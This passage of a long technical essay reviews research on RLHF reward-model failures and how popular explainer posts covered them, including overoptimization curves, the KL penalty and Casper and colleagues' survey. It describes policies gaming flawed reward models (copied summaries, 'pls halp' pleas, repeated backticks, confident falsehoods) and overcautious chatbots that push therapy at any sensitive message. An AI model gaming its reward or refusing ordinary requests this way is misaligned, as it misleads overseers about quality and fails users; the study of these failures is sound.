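There is less evidence for 2026. Lambert and Timbers's slides outline that year's recipes as stages of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, without mentioning a reward model. Developers may still use reward models within those stages. MiMo-V2-Flash's teacher models went through what the slides call older-style recipes, and GLM-5's final run on general requests must have involved scoring some answers that have no single correct form. A developer could do that with a reward model or by asking an existing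 language model to judge.

In the book's chapter on preference data, Lambert argues that such data is so rich that it is "difficult to replace this style of optimization at all". He still considers RLHF the main method for style, tone and subtle preferences. The reward model, which used to score every answer, now seems to be used only for answers that no other method can score.

### From the 2022 post to a textbook

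Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is in effect the successor to the Hugging Face post. According to the book's change log, Lambert bought its web address in May 2024, drafted the first chapters that August and finished a first full version in April 2025. Manning published the print edition in July 2026, and the text remains free online. The book is a much more demanding introduction than the post, and Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)* recommends it to people who have finished a computer science degree.

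The three steps that Lambert calls "canonical" still organise the book. The introduction goes through them in order and ends with a model that is often ready for users, so someone who stopped reading there would think training is a single pass, as in OpenAI's diagram. But in the caption to the book's own three-step diagram, Lambert calls the process "early", and the training chapter follows that diagram with a figure that shows a model going through many rounds. Later chapters cover rejection sampling, DPO, reasoning and distillation.

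Calling the three-step recipe "canonical" is partly a judgement made in hindsight. Lambert cites the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic's paper and his own Hugging Face post for the recipe, but only the InstructGPT paper has the three steps in the form he gives. Anthropic skipped the supervised step, and Lambert's post listed pretraining as step 1.

The list of model recipes has also grown. Manning's table of contents for the chapter lists InstructGPT, Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1, and the online version adds a part on MOPD. In Interconnects, Lambert admits that the book's title is "a little outdated", which he attributes partly to battles over the publishing process. About a quarter of the book covers reinforcement learning, and much of that is useful whether the reward comes from people or from a checker.

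Lambert now divides post-training as a whole into three methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF and DPO) and RLVR. Unlike OpenAI's steps, developers can combine these methods in various orders. This is a more durable way to teach the subject because both R1 and Llama 3 fit the list without changes.

### The parts of the diagram that still hold

Developers have kept the order of OpenAI's steps more consistently than the number. Most still have a model imitate good answers before they train it by trial and error, because a model that almost never produces a good answer has almost nothing to learn from when its answers are scored. R1-Zero showed that a strong base model can be trained without the imitation step, but DeepSeek still included it when training R1.

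In the third column, a policy writes an answer to a prompt, a reward model scores the answer, and the score is used to update the policy. This is also still an accurate picture of reinforcement learning for language models, if "reward model" is read as "reward model or checker" and PPO as one algorithm among several. The second column now applies mainly to qualities that people have to judge for themselves. The labeler who writes answers in the first column is now the least typical part of the diagram, since so many demonstrations come from other models.

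## What was known about the failures of reward models when the posts were written?

By December 2022, when Hugging Face published its explainer, researchers had spent three years documenting how reward models for language fail. OpenAI had published four papers with relevant experiments since September 2019, and Anthropic had published one in April 2022. The early papers mostly describe particular failures. The last, from October 2022, measures how far a developer can optimize a policy against a reward model before its answers get worse.

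### Summaries that copied the source

In 2019 OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which describes training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each task, labelers chose the best of four summaries 60,000 times. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

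The model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. It was somewhat selective, skipping openings such as "hi" and "okay". Even so, labelers slightly preferred a baseline that always copied the first three sentences, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

This happened partly because the instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. For a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, the counts were 8 and 19. Labelers could also work faster if they mainly checked for copying.

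The reward model had fitted the labelers' choices well, but those choices did not reflect what the researchers wanted. On Reddit posts, a researcher and a labeler picked the same summary out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% for random choice. (The main text gives 46% for researchers and labelers, but the appendix gives that as the rate between two labelers.) The researchers could not detect the problem from the 96% win rate, because it came from the same workforce that had supplied the training data.

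The team also tried training without the KL penalty. The reward here came from a classifier the team had trained on Amazon reviews to classify text as positive or not. The policy soon produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated its output 99.97% likely to be positive.

The best-known failure in the paper was a programming error. The team was training a model to continue stories in a positive tone when a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy got the highest reward for the text people would rate lowest. That would normally produce incoherent text, but the same error flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the policy close to natural language. Labelers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent.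 The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler halt a run, as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord.

The reward model worked in this case, since it identified very accurately what labelers disliked. The accident reveals more about the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent while its content became as bad as possible.

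### Ratings that fell as scores rose

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers more closely, and the labelers' judgments agreed well with the researchers'. This let them study a different problem, which was what happens when a policy is trained too hard against a reasonably good reward model. They trained several policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the reference ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the labelers' ratings fell further below the reward model's predictions, until higher reward model scores went with worse summaries.

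The appendix prints eight summaries from a policy that had been over-optimized against its reward model. For a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics, the policy wrote that he "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and went on to swear about it. All eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the words "negatively effecting" and the misspelling "thoght", and end in a plea such as "pls halp". They still convey roughly what each post was about. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model was about 250, which means that in a summary of 48 tokens, it made a typical token about 180 times as probable as the reference model did.

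The team looked for the reward model's faults with hand-made tests. It asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model gave the edited version a higher score. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, favoured it 89% of the time, the same as people did. When the edit made it shorter, the reward model favoured it only 66% of the time, against 76% for people. (The main text gives 63% for the reward model.)

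In another test, the team added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the version with the question higher in 66% of cases. The policy that ended every summary with a plea for help was trained against a reward model of that size. This preference is a plausible origin for "pls halp", though Stiennon and colleagues do not make the connection, and the tests may have used a later version of the model.

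A larger reward model did better on some tests and worse on others. The added question misled the 6.7-billion-parameter model much less often, but in 42% of cases that model scored a post's title higher when the title appeared twice, compared with 15% for the smaller model. Both did very well on a test that swapped the roles of the people in a summary, with the larger model choosing the correct version 97% of the time. A reward model can therefore pass a demanding test of meaning and still have faults that a policy can exploit.

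Accuracy also fell on the trained policy's own summaries. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 70% of pairs from a supervised model and 62% of pairs from a policy trained with RLHF. Labelers also agreed with one another less often, on 71% of the supervised model's pairs and about 60% of the RLHF policy's, so at least part of the decline came from closer comparisons rather than a worse reward model.

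### New judges and new data

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model could predict the preferences of people who had not helped to train it. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the groups and repeating each run with three random seeds. The models predicted the preferences of familiar labelers with about 72% accuracy and those of new labelers with about 70%.

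The small drop is good evidence that the reward model had not just learned the habits of particular labelers. But it reveals little about overoptimization, because both groups judged the same kind of answers, whereas reinforcement learning changes the answers. Ouyang and colleagues said they included a KL penalty to mitigate overoptimization.

Anthropic came closer to testing this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and used the other only to check the results. They did this with seven sizes of model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

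The two reward models agreed at first. In the run that Anthropic highlights, after about 150,000 training samples, the one used for training began to give higher scores than the one used for checking. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The method needs no new human judgments, but it probably underestimates the problem. Both reward models were trained on the same crowdworkers' judgments of the same models' answers, so they may share faults that comparing them can't reveal.

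Anthropic also tested its reward models on two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other confidently states that the country has 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 votes, when the correct numbers are 538 and 270. The reward models scored the second answer much higher. On the set of test questions that included this one, the best reward model chose correctly 86% of the time, and its three most confident mistakes all favoured a polished falsehood over an honest admission of ignorance. The reward models may have done so badly because they had trained only on text from language models, whereas people had written these answers.

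Overoptimization also affected Anthropic's chatbots. Earlier in the project, many of its policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Anthropic concluded that it had trained these policies too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Their harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the range in the reward model's training data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the normal range.

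### An experiment with an artificial judge

These papers showed that overoptimization happens, but measuring it precisely would have required a large number of human judgments across many policies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, called it the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth.

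The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. The researchers kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained policies against a proxy, as RLHF normally does with a reward model, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved. Gold scores required only computing time, so the researchers could check as often as they liked.

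They raised the proxy's score using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, they generated n answers from an unchanged model and kept the one the proxy scored highest. The appendix shows the answers selected this way for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers to choose from | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
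| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked the right one. With a hundred, it picked a tornado, which it scored much higher than the right answer but the gold model scored much lower. Scores on a single question are erratic, and the gold score on this one recovers at the end, but averages over many questions are much smoother.

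The last row also shows a limit of the experiment, because the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, although most people would say the sponge is the answer. Gao and colleagues measured how far a proxy departs from another reward model, and they acknowledge that the gap between a reward model and what people want is an additional source of error. Their method could not have detected the copying of 2019, for example, because the labelers' own judgments were at fault.

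### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the distance d, which is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. On average, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

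where R is the improvement over the starting model. The researchers estimated α and β from the data. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality improves at the start and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it down.

An example with α = 1 and β = 0.25 shows the shape of the best-of-n curve. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers sampled, so each distance corresponds to a particular value of n.

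| Distance d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | Quality R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | About 150 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | About 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives no better result than choosing from six, but takes thousands of times as much computation. The table also shows why best-of-n sampling is fairly safe in practice, since a developer would need millions of answers per prompt to lose the whole gain.

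In general, this curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.) The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n, so it falls more gradually. It cannot be exactly right for very small distances, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

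The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. They tested the formula for reinforcement learning less rigorously, by fitting it to the early part of each run and comparing it with the rest.

Several other results matter for anyone who builds such a system:

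- Larger proxies gave better results. For reinforcement learning, α stayed the same for every size of proxy while β shrank, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, but 8,000 different comparisons helped considerably.
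- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level. Its quality peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy any faster.
- Reinforcement learning used up far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same score. A given divergence is therefore safe or unsafe only for a particular method.

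### Why the highest score selects for errors

A proxy's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. Choosing the answer with the highest score favours high quality, but it also favours large positive errors. Similarly, when nobody at an auction knows exactly what an object is worth, the winner is usually someone who overestimated its value.

Suppose that quality and error are independent, both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring answer out of 100 will have a score of about 3.5 on average, and half of that will be error. Its true quality will be about 1.8. In the general formula that Gao and colleagues prove, the expected quality is the score multiplied by

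Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. A noisier proxy therefore wastes more of the effort.

But this alone cannot explain why quality falls. With 10,000 answers to choose from, the winner's score rises to about 5.4 and its true quality to about 2.7. The score exaggerates the improvement, but quality still rises, and the formula implies that it keeps rising as the number of answers grows.

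Quality falls only if the proxy makes larger errors on unusual answers than on ordinary ones. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is a kind of gibberish absent from the proxy's training data. Its true quality is −3, but the proxy scores it 10, higher than any ordinary answer. All other answers are unchanged.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that gibberish is among them | Average quality of the winner |
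|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −0.9 |

Quality rises, levels off and then collapses, even though the proxy is equally accurate in the first and last rows. An accuracy test on a few thousand ordinary answers would probably not include any of the gibberish. Reinforcement learning leads to the same collapse in a different way. Once the policy happens to write something the proxy overrates, each update makes similar text more likely, and the policy soon writes it often.

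Gao and colleagues thought that both effects were at work in their experiment. They attributed the gap between the proxy's and the gold model's rates of improvement to random error, and the later decline mostly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a policy may keep making its answers longer after the extra words have stopped helping, which they had seen in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup. They did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

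### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. To test its effect, they trained policies with penalties of different strengths, using 1.2 billion parameters for both the policy and the proxy reward model.

At any given distance from the starting model, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but the same gold score. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away sooner, and its gold score levelled off there. The effect was "akin to early stopping", or ending the training run earlier. The penalty therefore did not lead the policy to better answers, but at the right strength it could keep a policy from going past its best point. Gao and colleagues had some evidence that this result depends on the training settings.

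Their runs seem to conflict with Lambert's remark that training without the penalty does not work at all, and with the gibberish that OpenAI got in 2019. Training length could explain much of the difference, because a policy trained without the penalty improves at first and deteriorates later. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift. In Gao's experiments, this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the penalty did, and the researchers did not know why.

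Anthropic's experience also suggests that the penalty is not essential. Its researchers multiplied the KL divergence by only 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so they usually deducted less than 0.1 from the reward. They thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

Collecting fresh comparisons was a more promising remedy, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much it would help. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts that final quality will be βd log k higher than with one round. Going from one round to four adds about 1.4βd, and going from four to sixteen adds the same amount. Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption. Their estimate still supports the repeated rounds that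 Anthropic and Meta used.

### Later tests

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which train without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a simple curve based on the KL divergence. The problem must therefore come at least partly from the limited preference data that both approaches learn from.

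The exact formula is less certain than the general shape, because a quadratic curve in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted the DPO results about as well. The 2024 paper also tested a correction for length, which smaller models were especially prone to exploiting. The correction did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse, perhaps because a policy that can no longer exploit one fault exploits another.

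Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with newer and larger models. They wanted to know how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not been able to express in a formula. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 answers to each and formed up to 300,000 pairs.

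They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. The factor p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, so pM is roughly the number of useful comparisons. While K is the smaller of the two quantities, the limit rises with the square root of the KL divergence, as in the early part of Gao's curves. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data sets the limit and moving further brings no benefit. A formula of this form explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their experiments.

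The result supports the idea that a reward model is useful only up to a certain distance, though the formula describes a limit and does not predict that quality falls beyond it. Both later studies used a model as the judge, so the human ratings that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020 remain important evidence that people notice the decline too.

The logarithm is discouraging for developers because increasing the number of useful comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling on quality by only about 11%. A company can postpone overoptimization by buying more preference data, but each further improvement costs many times as much as the one before.

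## What did the explainers say about these failures, and what did they leave out?

Most of the explainers mention that a reward model can give a bad answer a high score, usually in a sentence or two explaining the KL penalty, and then return to how training works. Of the ten explainers in the table, only AssemblyAI's December 2022 post names overoptimization, points to examples of it and says the penalty doesn't fully prevent it. "Partly" means that the writer touches on a point but leaves out the name, figure or explanation that would make it useful.

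| Explainer | Reward-model accuracy | Overoptimization named | Example of a failure | Limits of the KL penalty | Rewarding what only looks good | How to detect failure | Gao and colleagues cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, December 2022 | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AssemblyAI, December 2022 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Unclear |
| TechTalks, January 2023 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
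| Weights & Biases, year not shown | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Huyen, May 2023 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Ramponi, long guide, May 2023 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ramponi, on limits, April or August 2023 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Interconnects, mid-2023 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Ahead of AI, autumn 2023 | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
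| *The Story of RLHF*, late 2023 | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Coverage did not improve over time, since the two latest posts have one "partly" each. Hugging Face and AssemblyAI revised their December posts, so some of the wording may be newer than the posts' dates.

### The penalty as a cure

Hugging Face covers the problem in one sentence, which says that without the penalty, the policy can start to write text that is "gibberish but fools the reward model". TechTalks calls the reward model an "imperfect approximation" of human preferences and warns that the policy may learn to get high scores by breaking the rules of grammar or logic. Thakur writes at Weights & Biases that noisy training can carry the policy too far from "the range where the reward is valid", which implies that the scores are reliable only for some texts.

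Huyen best explains why quality eventually falls, and the explanation is essentially right. The reward model was not trained on the vast majority of possible responses to a prompt, so it may mistakenly give some of them an extremely high or low score. Training the language model would then favour the responses with mistakenly high scores.

All four then offer the penalty as the solution. TechTalks presents it as the way to prevent shortcuts, while Hugging Face and Huyen describe what goes wrong without it. But a developer also has to choose the right strength for the penalty, since OpenAI's 2020 team had found the decline in quality by varying that strength. A reader of the explainers will reasonably conclude that the problem disappears once the penalty is in place.

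Hugging Face's 2023 tutorial *StackLlama* describes an example from its own training of Meta's LLaMA model on questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. Sometimes the reward suddenly jumped, and the policy's answers were mostly repetitions of the three backticks that mark a block of code. Answers with code usually ranked higher on Stack Exchange, so the reward model had learned to score the marks highly. The tutorial says that the problem was fairly rare and that the KL penalty used in training should generally counteract it, but also that PPO "will exploit these imperfections" if it gets the chance.

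The backticks are a better teaching example than "gibberish" because they show where the reward model's fault came from, how the policy used it and how the programmers noticed. Hugging Face later added a July 2023 paper to its explainer's reading list, but did not add the backticks example.

The word "gibberish" also obscures the failures that not everyone could spot by reading a few answers. Repeated backticks are easy to see, but the copied summaries of 2019 are not, nor is the problem with the fluent answer about American elections that Anthropic's reward models preferred to an honest admission of ignorance. TechTalks also makes the failures seem obvious by mentioning only errors of grammar and logic.

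The Hugging Face post acknowledges that models trained with RLHF can still produce harmful or false text without any sign of uncertainty. It attributes this to working in "an inherently human problem domain", then discusses the cost of data, disagreement between annotators and better reinforcement learning algorithms. A better algorithm would not correct a faulty reward model, and might only lead the policy to exploit the faults sooner. The post mentions "reward hacking" once, without defining it, in a list of problems that a software library had helped researchers study.

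In the post's reading list, Hugging Face describes the paper by Gao and colleagues as a study of "the scaling properties of the learned preference model". This is accurate, because the paper compares reward models of different sizes, but it omits the main finding, that the policy's answers get worse when training goes on too long. The only hint of it in the list is the word "Overoptimization" in the paper's title.

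### AssemblyAI's list of shortcomings

AssemblyAI's December post ends its list of shortcomings with "wireheading-type issues". The term originally referred to stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through a wire, and AI researchers use it for a system that tampers with its own reward. Ramponi, the post's author, explains that a model can learn to manipulate its reward system, which leads to an "over optimized policy" that repeats whatever patterns the reward model scores highly. He refers readers to the table in OpenAI's 2020 paper that shows the summaries ending in "pls halp".

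"Wireheading" is a loose name for this. The policy in RLHF finds texts that the reward model overrates, but it does not tamper with the reward model, whose parameters stay fixed while the policy trains. Ramponi's next remark is more exact. He says that training searches for inputs that raise the reward model's output, while keeping those inputs close to what the supervised model would write. He calls the KL penalty a "patch" and links to a preprint on the limits of the approach, which he does not name in the text. The paper by Gao and colleagues would fit his description, but so would others.

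Ramponi also proposes testing whether the reward model ranks the same answers in the same order, as it should, when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, a developer could compare the rankings for "How do I make pizza?" and "What is the way to make a pizza?" The test needs no new human judgments. Ramponi knew of no experiment that had checked this. OpenAI's hand-made tests of 2020 did not, because they changed the summaries but not the posts.

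He also lists a problem with evaluation. Labelers' biases shape the reward model through their rankings, and they also affect the final test because labelers rate the finished model. The test can therefore miss faults that training introduced, as happened with the copied summaries.

AssemblyAI's later articles cover overoptimization less well. Ramponi's May 2023 guide correctly describes it as a policy earning a high reward while getting worse at the actual task. But the guide credits PPO with preventing this and does not mention the KL penalty. His article on how things may go wrong leaves overoptimization out. AssemblyAI's December post now recommends that article as the up-to-date review of RLHF's limitations, although the article lacks the "patch" and the examples.

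### Answers that people wrongly prefer

The article on limits is stronger on the difficulty of evaluating RLHF. Ramponi notes that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the supervised model even though InstructGPT hallucinated more, and he takes this as a sign of that difficulty. He writes that human ratings are slow, expensive and subjective, and that truthfulness is especially hard to judge. Automatic tests have their own problems. When Yannic Kilcher trained a model called GPT-4chan on extreme, unmoderated conversations, its score on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, went up significantly.

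Huyen reports the same InstructGPT result but draws no conclusion from labelers' preference for the model that invented more. Neither writer connects this preference to how the reward model is trained, which relies on the same kind of judgment. If labelers overlook an invented date, the reward model learns to treat invented dates as acceptable, and training doesn't discourage the policy from inventing them.

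Lambert comes closer in Interconnects when he describes annotators judging facts by gut feeling. He is also the only one of these writers to give a figure for the reward model's accuracy, 60–70% agreement with annotators, and he says the annotators disagree among themselves too often for it to go much higher. He warns that reinforcement learning can take a model outside the range of text its reward model was trained on, and wishes "good luck" to anyone who trains against a reward model they do not understand. But he does not describe what would happen to the model's answers.

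By contrast, Wolfe's *The Story of RLHF* describes reward models as "surprisingly accurate" and concludes that training against one tends to produce a good model. He also recommends using the reward model to evaluate a language model's outputs. This is reasonable for a language model that was never optimized against that reward model. But a policy trained against it would keep scoring higher as its answers got worse, so the developer would not see the decline.

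Wolfe summarises OpenAI's 2020 paper at length and reports its finding that reward models improve with size and data, but leaves out its finding that summaries got worse under heavy training. He also briefly mentions that using ROUGE (a measure of the words a summary shares with a reference summary) as the reward can produce summaries that people rate poorly. This is overoptimization of a simpler reward, and he could have applied the same warning to the learned reward.

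Raschka does not discuss reward-model failure in Ahead of AI. He comes closest when discussing a comparison in which people rated models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback about equally. He cautions that such ratings only partly capture safety and truthfulness.

### Huyen's missing section

Huyen held back a section on limitations because of length, and she does not appear to have published it as a separate post. Some of the material may have gone into her later writing.

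She lists biases in human preference, the challenge of evaluation and the ownership of data as examples of what the missing section contained. The part on evaluation might have covered how developers detect a failing reward model. Overoptimization is not among her examples, so the section may not have explained it either. The post's length explains the gaps in her treatment of bias and evaluation, but not why she presented the penalty as sufficient, since she kept that passage and could have qualified it in a few words.

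### The five problems in a full account

A survey from July 2023 shows what a complete account would have contained. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a problem "tractable" if developers could deal with it by improving RLHF, and "fundamental" if they would need a different method. Their section on the reward model lists five problems:

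- One person's values are hard to express as a reward, because they depend on context and change over time (fundamental).
- A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society (fundamental).
- A reward model can learn the wrong thing even from correct labels (tractable).
- Training hard against an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking (fundamental).
- Reward models are difficult and expensive to evaluate (tractable).

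The explainers did best on the diversity of human preferences. TechTalks writes that no reward model can fit the norms of every society, AssemblyAI writes that RLHF wrongly treats preferences as uniform and unchanging, and Huyen writes that no single formula can capture them. This point is probably popular because readers can follow it without technical knowledge.

Hugging Face and AssemblyAI also say, in almost the same words, that disagreement between annotators adds variance to the data. Casper and colleagues object to treating disagreement as noise. When groups of people want different things, a reward model trained this way learns the majority's preferences, and the minority's count as errors.

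Few of the explainers say that a reward model can go wrong even when its labels are right. Hugging Face writes that RLHF is "only as good as the quality of its human annotations". This is fair as an upper limit, but it suggests that good annotations are enough. In the backticks example, the votes on Stack Exchange may have been sensible, but the reward model still learned to reward the backticks around code instead of the quality of the answer.

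Half of the explainers mention reward hacking in some form. None suggests that it might be a permanent feature of RLHF, which is what Casper and colleagues mean when they call it fundamental. One reason they give is that reward models learn from what people approve of rather than what benefits them. They cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. They also cite evidence from a range of simulated tasks that more capable models are more likely to hack their rewards. That evidence may not apply to language models, since Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy exploited its reward model no faster than a smaller one.

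Casper and colleagues, like AssemblyAI, point out that evaluation depends on the same human approval as training, because developers usually test a reward model by training a policy against it and asking people to judge the result. They add that overoptimization is hard to detect without fresh labels for the kind of text the policy has begun to write. Developers can also track the policy's KL divergence, or train several reward models and watch for growing disagreement between them. None of the ten explainers describes these methods.

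The survey also covers a weakness of the comparisons themselves. Suppose type A answers are always worth 1 to the judge. Type B answers are worth 10, but the judge recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates them at 0. The judge's ratings of B average 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model trained with the usual loss would score A about 0.4 higher, and the policy would learn to write A, the less valuable answer.

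Huyen mentions this weakness briefly, when she notes that comparisons do not record how much better the preferred answer is. Raschka describes a possible remedy in Ahead of AI without presenting it as one. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 also marked how much better the chosen answer was, from "significantly" to "negligibly". Meta could then subtract a margin m from the score gap in the loss:

loss = −log σ(s_w − s_l − m)

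A larger margin trains the reward model to put more distance between the two scores. In the example, suppose that every win for B gets a margin m and every win for A gets none. The two scores are equal when 0.4σ(m) = 0.6 × 0.5, so m is about 1.1. With any larger margin, the reward model would score B higher.

Even Casper and colleagues' section on the reward model does not discuss whether the KL penalty prevents reward hacking. They mention only that models trained without a penalty often produce nonsense, a point similar to Hugging Face's. Elsewhere they warn that the penalty keeps the policy close to a base model that learned biases from the web.

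### The case for the authors

The bloggers can say that they left things out because their posts were short, their readers were beginners, and the research was new, and that they linked to the papers for anyone who wanted more.

Lack of space does not explain the omissions well. AssemblyAI covers the name, the examples, the penalty and its limits in about 130 words. Hugging Face devotes more than that to software libraries, and Huyen devotes several paragraphs to whether developers will run out of text for pretraining. Both subjects are reasonable choices, but including them shows that there was space available. Wolfe's article and Ramponi's May guide are both very long, so lack of space cannot explain what they leave out.

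Writing for beginners is a good reason to leave out the formulas of Gao and colleagues, and perhaps accuracy figures, but not the idea of over-optimization. A beginner who has followed an explanation of the reward model can understand that labelers may favour long answers and that the policy will then pad its own. None of the ten explainers uses the example of ChatGPT's wordiness, which OpenAI had blamed partly on over-optimization.

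A better excuse for the omissions is that the research was new. Casper and colleagues write that research and product teams knew about many of RLHF's shortcomings, but that little public work had organised them. Their announcement, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, describes a survey of over 250 papers, more than a blogger could be expected to read. The methods for detecting overoptimization were also unsettled. The finding that the KL penalty works much like early stopping came from a single paper, which Gao and colleagues had published only about two months before the first explainers, so a writer in December 2022 could fairly have left it out.

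The basic problem was known much earlier. Aouad and colleagues trace the concern about optimising the wrong objective to a 1960 paper by Norbert Wiener, and OpenAI had published examples from language models in 2019 and 2020. Gao and colleagues' paper predates every explainer in the table. This excuse is weakest for Raschka and Wolfe, who wrote after the survey appeared.

The links help only a reader who knows what to look for. Hugging Face's reading list includes all five OpenAI and Anthropic papers that had documented these failures by December 2022, so the Hugging Face writers knew the literature. But the list describes each of the five by its subject or method, without mentioning any failure. AssemblyAI's link to a specific table is more useful because Ramponi first explains what the table shows.

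The least excusable fault is suggesting that the KL penalty solves the problem. Hugging Face and Huyen could have written that the penalty reduces the risk, which would have required no new research, mathematics or extra length.

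## How did the posts become course reading, and what did readers take from them?

Hugging Face's post was in use at Stanford by April 2023, four months after publication, and slides from 2025 still credited Lambert. Some teachers assigned a post as reading. Others credited it as a source for their own lectures or copied its figures, which didn't send students to the post itself. The posts' omissions matter less to people who read them as part of a good course, because the teacher can fill them in.

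Most of the courses described here turned up in English-language web searches for the posts by name. These examples show that teachers used the explainers, but not what share of courses included them. Academic citation counts would also miss most of these uses, because citation indexes seldom cover slides and reading lists.

### Courses that assigned the posts

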